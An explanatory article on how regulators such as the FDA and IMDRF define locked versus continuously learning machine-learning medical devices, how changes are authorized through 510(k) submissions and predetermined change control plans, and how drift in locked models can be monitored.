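# Locked and adaptive algorithms in medical device regulation

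## What "locked" and "continuously learning" mean

In machine learning, a computer works out a program's rules from example data instead of a programmer writing them. Medical devices that use it include programs that mark suspected cancers on scans and insulin delivery systems that predict a patient's blood glucose. A maker trains and tests the software, then asks a regulator for permission to sell it. The regulator judges the version it receives, but the maker can later retrain the software on newer data, and some software could even keep training itself inside the hospital. To describe how much a device may change after review, regulators usually use "locked" for one that stays the same and "continuously learning" for one that keeps changing, though neither term has a single agreed meaning.

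Suppose a company sells a model that reads chest X-rays and scores each one from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of pneumonia. The company could sell a frozen version, which never changes after sale. It could sell a yearly version, which its engineers retrain every year on new X-rays and send to all customers. Or it could sell a self-training version, which retrains itself at each hospital on that hospital's own X-rays.

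### The regulators and their documents

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, and it treats software as a device when the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device can reach the market by three routes, depending mainly on its risk. Most devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent can go through De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must use evidence about the device itself to show that it is safe and effective. The chest X-ray model would probably go through a 510(k), because similar products are already on sale.

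Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators try to bring their rules closer together. *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (Pugh and Loh, 2026) lists the forum's members as Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the US. The forum makes no law, so its definitions are best read as common reference points that a given country may or may not have adopted. In a review of uptake, IMDRF (2025) explained that each regulator decides for itself whether to implement a document and may need a year or more to do so. The next review (IMDRF, 2026) again graded each member's uptake as full, partial or absent. It gave the EU and the United States different grades for the forum's 2014 scheme for sorting medical software by risk, although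 the FDA had based its own 2019 proposals partly on that scheme.

### The model, the training algorithm and the device

A training algorithm goes through example data and adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions fit the examples. The result is the model used on patients. A trained model calculates *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the X-ray film, *y* is the score and *θ* is the set of weights. Only training changes *θ*, so a model in ordinary use learns nothing from its patients unless somebody connects a training algorithm to it and lets the new weights take effect.

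The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft known to regulators as N93, distinguishes the device from the model because a device may contain several models along with other functions. One model can also support different kinds of output. The draft's example is a thermometer that could show a temperature in degrees, a word such as "fever", or a plain positive or negative. In the X-ray product, ordinary code compares the model's score with a cut-off to determine whether to flag the film for a doctor. Changing the cut-off would change the device's behavior but not the model.

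### The FDA's 2019 definitions

The contrast between locked and adaptive software entered the FDA's vocabulary largely through its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The agency said the paper was not even draft guidance. The paper mainly proposed that makers could agree on certain future changes with the agency in advance, but its definitions have been used separately from that proposal. It uses "algorithm" where the IMDRF would write "model".

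In a footnote, the FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that gives "the same result each time the same input is applied" and "does not change with use". Its examples were static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. Two pages later, in the main text, the FDA repeated only the condition about identical results. An adaptive algorithm "changes its behavior using a defined learning process", so the same input may produce different outputs before and after a change. The FDA divided this process into two stages, learning and updating. The algorithm learns when, for example, new cases are added to an existing training database, and it is updated when the new version goes into service. The aim could be to suit the local patient population or a particular physician's preferences, to improve as data accumulate, or to change what the device is for.

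The frozen X-ray model is locked under either wording, and the self-training one is adaptive. The version retrained yearly is harder to classify. The FDA said that locked algorithms "may use manual processes for updates and validation", which describes engineers who retrain a model once a year. But those engineers also follow the two stages of adaptation, since they add a year's films to the training database and later release a new version. Automation cannot separate the two categories either, because the FDA called the adaptive process "possibly fully automated". The paper avoids the difficulty by placing devices on a spectrum from locked to continuously learning.

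It also uses "locked" in another sense. The devices that the FDA had authorized by 2019 typically had algorithms that were "locked" before marketing, and a change beyond the original authorization would probably need a new review. In this sense, the lock restricts what the maker can sell. The maker of the yearly version can retrain it in its own laboratory at any time, but may be unable to ship the result without the FDA's agreement.

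### The IMDRF's terms and its five aspects of a change

In 2022 the IMDRF published a glossary, *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices: Key Terms and Definitions* (N67). It defines continuous learning as training that changes the device with each exposure to data while the device is in use. Batch learning changes the device in discrete updates, each based on a defined set of data. A locked device does not change in use, but the IMDRF warned that people use "locked" in conflicting ways. It gave a similar warning about "validation", which software developers often use for a step in tuning a model and device regulators use for confirming that the finished product meets the needs of its intended use.

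Under these definitions, the yearly version learns in batches and is locked between releases. The self-training version learns continuously if its weights shift after every film, but it learns in batches if it saves up a month of films and then retrains on all of them, even though no engineer is involved. How often a device learns is separate from who controls the learning, but the word "adaptive" doesn't distinguish them. In a draft on risk management for these devices, ISO, the international standards body, similarly distinguishes retraining after a period of use from learning continuously from patient data.

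To describe a change more fully, N67 breaks it down into its cause, effect, trigger, domain and effectuation (how the change is put into practice). The two X-ray versions that change would compare as follows.

| Aspect of the change | Yearly version | Self-training version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | New films that the maker has gathered from many hospitals | New films from the one hospital where the device runs |
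| Effect | New weights, and so different scores for some films | New weights, and so different scores for some films |
| Trigger | A date in the maker's calendar | Each new film, or a set number of them |
| Domain | All customers alike | One hospital at a time |
| Effectuation | Engineers test the new model and release it | The device installs the new model itself |

The effect is the same in both columns, so a regulator who looked only at what had changed in the software could not tell them apart. The other aspects can also vary independently. For example, engineers could retrain the model by hand for a single hospital, and a device could retrain itself centrally and send one new model to every customer.

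Of the five, the domain perhaps bears most directly on evidence. Every customer has the same yearly version, so a test of this year's applies to all of them. If fifty hospitals run the self-training version, they will soon have fifty different models, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the rest. The IMDRF calls such changes heterogeneous, meaning "non-uniform changes that can be specific to one clinic", region or demographic group.

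### Planned updates, customization and localization

In a section of N93 on what users should know about a device, the IMDRF sorts devices by how their makers intend to update them. For models with no planned updates, it recommends describing the model's initial technology and performance. For models that will undergo discrete updates, users can receive information with each update, including whether it needed a regulator's approval. For models "designed to perform self-implementing updates", the information may also cover the update process and the objectives that guide it. The frozen version fits the first category, the yearly version the second, and the self-training version the third.

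This scheme makes clear where the yearly version belongs, which the FDA's 2019 wording had not. It is less helpful on how self-implementing updates work, because it does not distinguish continuous from batch learning. That difference can matter in practice, for example in cybersecurity, where the IMDRF draft suggests limiting updates to batches as one way to reduce unwanted access to a device. The IMDRF also concedes that adaptive and generative models may need considerations beyond those in the draft.

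The draft adds two terms for fitting a device to a particular site. Customization means adjusting parameters within a range of options that the maker has already validated. Localization means retraining the model on local data. Suppose the X-ray maker has tested cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A hospital with few radiologists on duty might customize the device by choosing 0.7 to receive fewer flags, while another hospital chooses 0.5 to miss fewer cases. A film that scores 0.62 then raises a flag only at the second hospital, although both use identical weights. If the maker instead localizes the device by retraining the model on the second hospital's films, the score itself may change, and the new weights will not yet have been tested there.

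The IMDRF counts both customization and localization as heterogeneous changes, but neither makes a device continuously learning. A maker can localize a model once, during installation, and then leave it frozen. Such a device differs from hospital to hospital but is still locked in use. The draft therefore calls for version control and a way to return to an earlier version. It also mentions predetermined change control plans, in which a regulator authorizes a list of future changes along with the device, as a possible route for both customization and localization.

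N93 appears still to be a draft, so its categories may change. The forum's management committee agreed in Singapore in March 2026 to publish it for 90 days of comment, according to the meeting's outcome statement (IMDRF, 2026). The comment period ran from 11 April to 11 July, and the working group was to consider the feedback before finalizing the text, according to the consultation page (IMDRF, 2026). In August the framework was still listed as a work item on the page of IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* working group. Officials of the FDA and its British counterpart chair the group, and its members include device companies as well as regulators. In early September the newest technical document on IMDRF's list was one on change control plans, dated 6 August (IMDRF, 2026).

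### Where the two-way split fails

All of these definitions developed around models that always give the same output for the same input. Generative models, which produce new text or images, often do not. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a summary for the agency's advisory committee, notes that makers may intend such products to give "variable outputs for the same inputs", whereas earlier kinds of model are generally reproducible even when nobody can fully explain them.

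The variation comes from random draws, not from learning. A language model writes text piece by piece. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The formula becomes *y* = *f*(*x*, *r*; *θ*), where *r* stands for the random draws. If the X-ray company sold a product that wrote its findings as a paragraph, the product could produce two differently worded reports from the same film, and occasionally two different findings, while *θ* stayed exactly as the regulator had reviewed it.

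Such a product fails the FDA's 2019 test of identical results, so it is not locked. It has no learning process that changes its behavior, so it is not adaptive either. It does meet the other condition in the footnote, that the algorithm does not change with use. It may pass the whole test if the maker sets the software to take the most likely piece every time, which makes the output much more repeatable but involves no learning. The test can also make an adaptive algorithm look locked. A model that retrains itself once a month gives the same score for the same film every day until the next update, so a hospital that ran one film twice in an afternoon would conclude that it was locked.

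For this reason, the narrower sense of "locked", a model whose weights must not change during use, is more workable. Repeatability of the output is a separate property that needs its own tests.

Even the narrower sense is hard to apply when the device maker does not control the weights. Many generative devices are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company, which may update it on its own schedule. A hospital's device could then behave differently even though its maker had changed nothing. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), another discussion paper that sets no policy, addresses this problem. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked how device makers could detect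 and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, and that it held the makers responsible for evaluating the finished device.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies a related gap in the existing rules. Under the US regulation on quality management, a design change triggers a maker's duty to verify a device again after release. But a generative device may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without any discrete modification that would trigger this duty. The agency took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

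## How a change is authorized, and why most devices stay locked

Under US rules, whether a device change needs a new submission depends on how it could affect patients, and the rules do not mention retraining. If a device reached the market through a 510(k) or De Novo classification, its maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software. The test is broader for devices with premarket approval, whose makers generally need a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

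The maker applies the test first. If it concludes that a change needs no submission, it records why, tests the change under its quality system (its documented procedures for design and production) and releases it.

### One retrained model under the rule

Suppose the X-ray company has retrained its yearly version on new films. Under the 2017 guidance, it would work through four questions:

1. Did it make the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity? No.
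2. Did it make the change solely to return the device to its cleared specification? Probably not, since the aim was a better model.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm, or a safeguard against one? Possibly, because the new weights might miss pneumonia on films that the old weights flagged.
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical performance? Almost certainly, because the company retrained the model in order to change its accuracy.

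The company would therefore probably need a new 510(k). In a similar example from the FDA, a manufacturer improves an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care, which changes how many it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The FDA concludes that this change needs a new 510(k).

The second question leaves some room for argument, because if the model's accuracy had slipped since clearance, the company might say that retraining only restored it. The guidance's examples of restoration are fixes for ordinary bugs, such as software that cut a specimen number short at an invalid character, and none involves retraining. In 2019, the FDA said that it expected many changes to machine learning software to involve retraining on new data, and that these changes would be subject to review under the 2017 guidance.

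The company also can't avoid a submission by showing that the new model is better. A change that could cause either significant improvement or significant harm needs a 510(k), even if it passes every test. Splitting the change into small steps doesn't help, because the company must compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, not with the previous version. According to the FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, a company can't amend an existing 510(k), so it has to file a new one. It must then wait for clearance before selling the changed device.

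Filing a submission for each retraining is slow but possible when a model is retrained once a year, whereas a model that retrained itself every night could need one every day.

### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

Under the FDA's 2019 proposal for agreeing on changes in advance, a maker would submit two documents with the original device. The first, the pre-specifications, would describe what the algorithm might become, which the FDA called a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The second, the algorithm change protocol, would describe how the maker would collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. If a change stayed inside the region and followed the protocol, the maker would only need to record it in its own files. The FDA called the two documents together a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and warned that it might need new legal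 powers to carry out the proposal fully.

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law on 29 December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a maker does not need to file a supplement for a change to an approved device if the change is consistent with an approved plan. A parallel provision covers 510(k) devices. The law applies to every kind of device, not only those that use AI. It also requires a company seeking a 510(k) by comparison with such a device to use the version that the FDA authorized before any planned changes, so competitors cannot rely on improvements made under the plan.

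The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's summary of the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan.

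The range of permitted changes narrowed between 2019 and 2024. Both documents use the example of software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves urgent films up the radiologist's queue. In the 2019 version, the maker could plan for the software to also alert nurses once it became accurate enough, a change the FDA classed as related to intended use. In the 2024 version, the maker plans only to improve sensitivity and to support more X-ray machines. The statute requires planned changes to keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA now considers most changes to the stated indications too difficult to judge in advance.

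### The three parts of a plan

Another example in the guidance is software for intensive care. It monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms.

The description of modifications states what will change and by how much. Here the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of unstable patients for whom the alarm sounds) must not drop by more than a fixed margin. The maker must show statistically that *s*₁ > *s*₀ − *δ*, where *s*₀ is the original sensitivity, *s*₁ is the new one and *δ* is the margin.

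The guidance doesn't set the numbers, so suppose that *s*₀ is 90% and *δ* is 2 points. The maker then has to rule out a sensitivity of 88% or less. A test that put the new sensitivity at 89%, with a confidence interval from 87.5% to 90.5%, would fail because the true figure might be below 88%. A larger test with the same estimate and an interval from 88.3% to 89.7% would pass. Each update is compared with the original device, so a maker can't keep passing while losing a point every time.

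The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out each change. It has the same four components as the 2019 protocol: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally collecting them at different sites than the training data. If a retrained model misses its targets and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and leave the old model in place.

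The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the original device with versions that each include one change, explains how the planned tests control the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

In the guidance's first scenario for the alarm software, the retrained model meets both targets, and the maker updates the labeling, informs users and releases the model without a submission. In the second, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability but had not planned for it and had no agreed method for testing predictions, so it needs a new submission.

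Even a change that is on the list also needs a new submission if the maker departs from the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model as planned but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard, the method that determines the right answer for each test case. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the maker may not ship it.

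### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers continuous learning, by which the FDA means any change to a model that software makes automatically. This definition is broader than the IMDRF's and would include a device that retrained itself in monthly batches. A maker must state in the plan whether each change will be automatic, manual or a mixture. The agency suggests limiting how far automatic changes can go, and it advises makers to discuss these changes with its reviewers before filing. It says only that it "will consider" plans with automatic changes, because they are more complex.

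If updates differ between sites, the maker should explain which local conditions require a local change, and each site's labeling should describe the version in use there. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the retrained model only at the hospitals where it applies. The plan should also state how often updates will occur. The FDA describes a device updated once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'", which would include the yearly X-ray version.

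The self-training X-ray version could therefore have a plan in principle. But in all six of the guidance's worked examples, the maker's staff retrain or test the software before release, so a maker planning a device that retrains itself has no example to follow. A review of AI biosensors, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

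### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases and identified 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorized plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the share of the 43 for which the researchers found each element reported:

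| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

At least some of the missing elements were probably in the plans but left out of the public summaries. The FDA reviews the whole plan, but makers can keep trade secrets out of the summary. The agency's list of what a summary should cover includes the planned changes, the tests and how users will hear about updates, but not the impact assessment. Of the plans that described notification, 70% relied on labeling or instructions for use, and 33% on messages in the software.

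The 5.4% may also understate interest in these plans. If a maker and the FDA can't agree on a plan during review, the maker can withdraw it and the agency may still authorize the device, but a count of authorized plans would miss that attempt. Another possible reason is that the final guidance came out almost two years into the study's three-year period.

Dabek and colleagues date the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, which is best read as the first in their sample, since the sample begins that year. In 2019, the FDA wrote that it had already reviewed modification plans in some De Novo decisions on genetic sequencing tests. Those reviews don't contradict the 2023 date, because they came before the statute and the agency did not describe the tests as AI devices.

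The plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was part of its original De Novo authorization, DEN220040, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The "22" in that number can cause confusion because it refers to the year of the request, not the year the FDA granted it.

### How well the evidence supports "nearly all are locked"

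Many accounts describe the AI devices on the market as locked, but usually without giving a count. The FDA stated in 2019 that authorized devices were typically locked, but gave no figure. When the final guidance came out in 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices then on sale were locked, also without a figure. Dabek and colleagues counted plans, but their count doesn't show how many devices are locked, because a device with a plan may still be locked between releases.

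The study's published figures allow an indirect estimate. A device without a plan can't lawfully retrain itself in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness unless its maker files a new submission each time. That applies to 751 of the 794 devices, or about 95%. The other 43 could include some that learn continuously, but the figures don't separate automatic changes from manual ones. Fibresolve, at least, does not appear to learn continuously, because its update was discrete, like the yearly X-ray version. Its developers retrained a locked model, tested it on patients whose data they had kept out of training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups. The retrained model also had to meet the statistical targets set for the original device.

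The estimate has a weakness, because some devices adapt in ways that the FDA reviewed as part of the original product. A maker needs no plan for such behavior, since the authorized device does not change. Some insulin-dosing systems, for example, adjust to the patient who wears them. Such a system might calculate how much insulin the patient has recently needed and enter that figure into a fixed formula. The same glucose reading could then lead to different doses in March and April, but the figure is only another input. The weights and the rule for adjusting the dose are still the ones that the FDA reviewed, and the maker could test that rule on many patients' records before sale. If the system instead retrained its prediction model on the patient's data, the weights would change, and it would be a real exception.

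Marketing language can obscure the same distinction. In August 2026, the term "self-updating" was applied to a GE HealthCare contouring product (software that outlines structures on medical scans). The term could mean that the model retrains itself, or that the software automatically installs new versions that engineers have trained and tested.

It is reasonable to infer from the rules and the small number of plans that very few authorized devices change their own weights in use, but this conclusion is not based on inspection of the devices.

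### Why makers lock their models

The best-documented reason most devices stay locked is legal. The FDA wrote in 2019 that the traditional system "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies", and until the end of 2022 no statute provided for changes agreed in advance. Since then, the law can't be the whole explanation, because a route for such changes exists and is open to continuous learning, but the makers of about 95% of recent devices did not use it.

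These plans also have drawbacks. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) webinar, officials stressed that plans are optional and said that a maker who wants to add one to a device already on sale will probably need a new 510(k). They also recommended limiting each plan to a few specific changes. A maker that expects to retrain its model only once, or doesn't yet know what it will want to change, may find it simpler to file a submission when it is ready to make a change.

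The demand for evidence is probably hardest to meet for devices that retrain themselves. A maker must specify its tests, its targets and its source of correct answers before it knows what the new model will look like. One panel of radiologists could label one set of test films for the yearly X-ray version, but fifty self-training versions might need fifty sets, which the hospitals would have to keep producing. This follows from the FDA's recommendations, but the sources here include no maker giving it as a reason for keeping a device locked.

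Engineering demands may also keep devices locked. The agency asks makers how they will track versions, monitor each site and return a device to an earlier version if an update goes wrong, all of which is harder when every hospital has its own model. These requirements are documented, but their influence on makers' decisions is inferred.

Explanations based on liability and commerce are plausible but have less evidence behind them. A company might fear being sued over an error by a model that none of its staff had tested, or might prefer to support a single version for all its customers. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, but concluded that "unidentified barriers" to using them remained. The obvious next step would be to ask the makers of the other 751 devices.

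### Other jurisdictions

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets EU requirements, unless the maker defined and documented the change at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device regulation, which will continue to apply alongside the Act. A maker could therefore have a change agreed under one law and still have to justify it under the other. The Act's requirements for AI in medical devices do not apply until August 2027 at the earliest.

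In 2023, the FDA and the UK and Canadian regulators jointly published guiding principles for PCCPs. The principles call for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable, but they are not law, and each country decides how to apply them. Canada has since included such plans in its guidance for machine learning devices. Japan acted earlier than the United States, amending its device law in 2019 so that a maker can have a plan for future changes confirmed in advance.

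## How a locked model loses accuracy, and what monitoring can detect

A locked model always gives the same X-ray the same score, but patients, X-ray machines and diseases change. IMDRF warns in draft N93 that a device can then produce "increasingly inaccurate or inappropriate outputs" even though its model is unchanged. The changes responsible are usually called drift. The draft identifies them as changes in the input data, in the patient population, and in how clinicians use the device or manage their patients.

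### Kinds of drift

Let *X* stand for the model's input, here a chest film, and *Y* for the patient's true diagnosis (pneumonia or not), as distinct from the model's score. Drift can affect *P*(*X*), the mix of films; *P*(*Y*), the share of patients who have pneumonia; or *P*(*Y*|*X*), the chance of pneumonia given a particular film.

The mix of films changes when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts sending the model more films from intensive care. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the relationship between a film's appearance and the correct diagnosis stays the same. In that case, the model loses accuracy only to the extent that it was already less accurate on the films that have become more common.

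The share of patients who are ill changes with the seasons, or when a hospital starts to X-ray people with milder symptoms. The relation between X-ray and illness changes when the same image comes to indicate a different disease, which is often called concept drift. In early 2020, for example, hazy patches in both lungs became a common sign of COVID-19, a disease missing from the training data of every existing model.

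These kinds of shift usually occur together. For example, if pneumonia becomes rarer but X-rays of patients with and without it look as they did before, a smaller share of patients with any given ambiguous X-ray will have pneumonia, so *P*(*Y*|*X*) falls along with *P*(*Y*).

### The same model with fewer ill patients

Suppose the X-ray product flags 90% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Suppose also that prevalence, the share of patients with pneumonia, falls from 10% to 2%. The results for every 1,000 patients are as follows.

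| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 16% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

The share of alarms that are correct is *sπ* / [*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)], where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *π* is prevalence. Only *π* has changed, but radiologists who used to find pneumonia in half of flagged patients now find it in about one in six, and they may stop taking the alarms seriously. A maker that reported only overall accuracy would see no change.

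The scores also become misleading. If a score of 0.5 used to mean an even chance of pneumonia, it now means a chance of about 16%. Statisticians call such a model badly calibrated, though it can still rank patients correctly from least to most likely to be ill.

### Drift in working models

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each one on the following nine years. These were research models, not authorized devices. All seven kept ranking patients well but increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The overestimation closely followed changes in how common kidney injury was (drift in *P*(*Y*)). Changes in the relation between the predictors and the outcome affected some types of model more than others.

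Drift can also occur within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) counted alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record software. The study compared the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The FDA had not authorized this model either, though hospitals were using it on patients. The counts can't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because many of the remaining patients were very ill.

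Both studies show that an unchanged model can behave differently within a few weeks or years. They are weaker evidence about authorized devices, especially imaging software, whose inputs may change less than hospital records do.

### Monitoring the inputs

The quickest way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs with those the maker tested the model on. For the X-ray product, the maker could track patients' ages, the make of the machine and the brightness of the films, or run a statistical test on the images themselves. This comparison doesn't require diagnoses, so it can raise an alert within days.

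Subasri and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model they monitored predicted death within two weeks and was again a research model, not an authorized device. Their system detected shifts in patients' demographics, where they had been admitted from and their laboratory tests, without using any outcome data.

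However, a shift in the inputs may do no harm. A new machine that makes every film slightly brighter would trigger an alert even if the model read the brighter films just as well. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) used a research model to test detection methods on chest films from before and after COVID-19 appeared. They found that the model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had drifted, and that detection depended heavily on the number of films. A maker therefore can't substitute one measurement for the other.

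The opposite error is more dangerous. If *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes while the films look the same, monitoring the inputs reveals nothing.

### Monitoring the outputs

A maker can also track the model's outputs, such as the average score or the share of films flagged. The surge in sepsis alerts would have shown up this way. IMDRF also suggests watching how users respond, since the maker may want to investigate if clinicians often override a device that seems to be working normally.

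The share of films flagged is a poor indicator of missed cases. At 2% prevalence, the X-ray product raises 116 alarms per 1,000 patients. If its sensitivity dropped from 90% to 85%, it would raise 115. Ordinary weekly variation would hide that difference, because most of the alarms come from healthy patients. A change in prevalence has a much larger effect. In the earlier example, it cut the count from 180 to 116 even though sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

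For generative devices, whose outputs vary anyway, the IMDRF draft recommends measures that separate expected variation from drift.

### Monitoring against confirmed diagnoses

The most direct way to monitor a locked model's accuracy is to compare its flags with the patients' eventual diagnoses. But the diagnoses may come late. A cancer that the model misses on a scan may not be found for a year or more, and by then the patient may be at another hospital.

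Undiscovered cases can also hide a model's loss of accuracy. Suppose doctors follow up every patient whom the X-ray product flags, but discover only one in five of the cases it misses. Out of 100 patients with pneumonia, the model flags 90 and misses 10, and the hospital learns about 2 of those 10. The measured sensitivity is 90 out of 92, or 98%. If the true sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the hospital learns about 3 of the 15 missed cases and measures 85 out of 88, or 97%, so a five-point loss appears as a loss of about one point.

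Models that predict a future event have a further problem, because successful treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose the intensive care alarm software correctly warns that 50 patients will become unstable. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent 30 of those events, the records will show 20 correct alarms and 30 apparently false ones. An improvement in treatment would then look like a decline in the model's accuracy. The X-ray product mostly avoids this problem, since treating pneumonia doesn't change whether the patient had it when the X-ray was taken.

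### How many cases it takes

Even with perfect diagnoses, small losses take a long time to detect. Suppose a maker wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from *p*₀ = 90% to *p*₁ = 85%. It uses a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of confirmed cases needed is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)² ≈ 316.

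Only patients who have the disease count toward sensitivity, so the number of patients depends on prevalence.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases | Patients at 10% prevalence | Patients at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 3,160 | 15,800 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 860 | 4,300 |

A hospital that takes 50 chest films a day, at 2% prevalence, sees about one new case a day and would need most of a year to detect the smaller fall. In that time the model would miss about 16 more patients than if its accuracy had not fallen. Fifty such hospitals using the same model could pool their cases and have enough in a week, but pooling can hide a problem that affects only one of them, such as a new X-ray machine. Detecting the same fall in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of all patients would take 79,000 films instead of 15,800.

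These figures also assume that the original 90% is exact, but it is an estimate from a test done before sale. If that test included 400 patients with pneumonia, the maker would need roughly 1,400 later cases instead of 316. If it included only 100, no number of later cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, because that estimate would be too uncertain.

Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a maker ran a separate test each month on a stable model, and each test had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. Methods designed for repeated checks can control that chance, but they usually take longer to detect a small change.

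### What regulators ask for

None of the main international documents sets a sample size or a limit on acceptable loss of accuracy. Principle 10 of IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) says it should be possible to give deployed models "an appropriate level of ongoing monitoring" in real use, with the effort depending on risk. It also calls for controls on the risks of retraining.

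IMDRF's draft N93 is more specific, and separates routine monitoring, which is often automatic and includes logs, alerts and incident handling, from structured studies of how the device performs in practice. The logs could record the inputs, the outputs, the model version and what the user did. The draft also recommends measuring performance at each site and in clinically relevant subgroups. It recommends deciding in advance what would trigger an investigation, such as a sustained decline in a measure that matters for safety, but leaves the exact numbers to the manufacturer. For adaptive devices, it suggests tracking the learning process as well as the results.

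As late as 30 September 2025, the FDA was asking the public for basic information on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The request included questions about performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### Who holds the data and who pays

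The law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring, but the hospital has most of the data. IMDRF acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on the sites to collect much of the data they need. For instance, the X-ray company may know every score its model produced but not know which patients had pneumonia unless the hospitals tell it.

Obtaining the diagnoses can take a lot of radiologists' time. To find 316 cases in a random sample at 2% prevalence, they would have to read about 15,800 films, which would take more than 500 hours at two minutes each. Reviewing only the films the model flagged would be much faster, but it would not find any cases the model missed.

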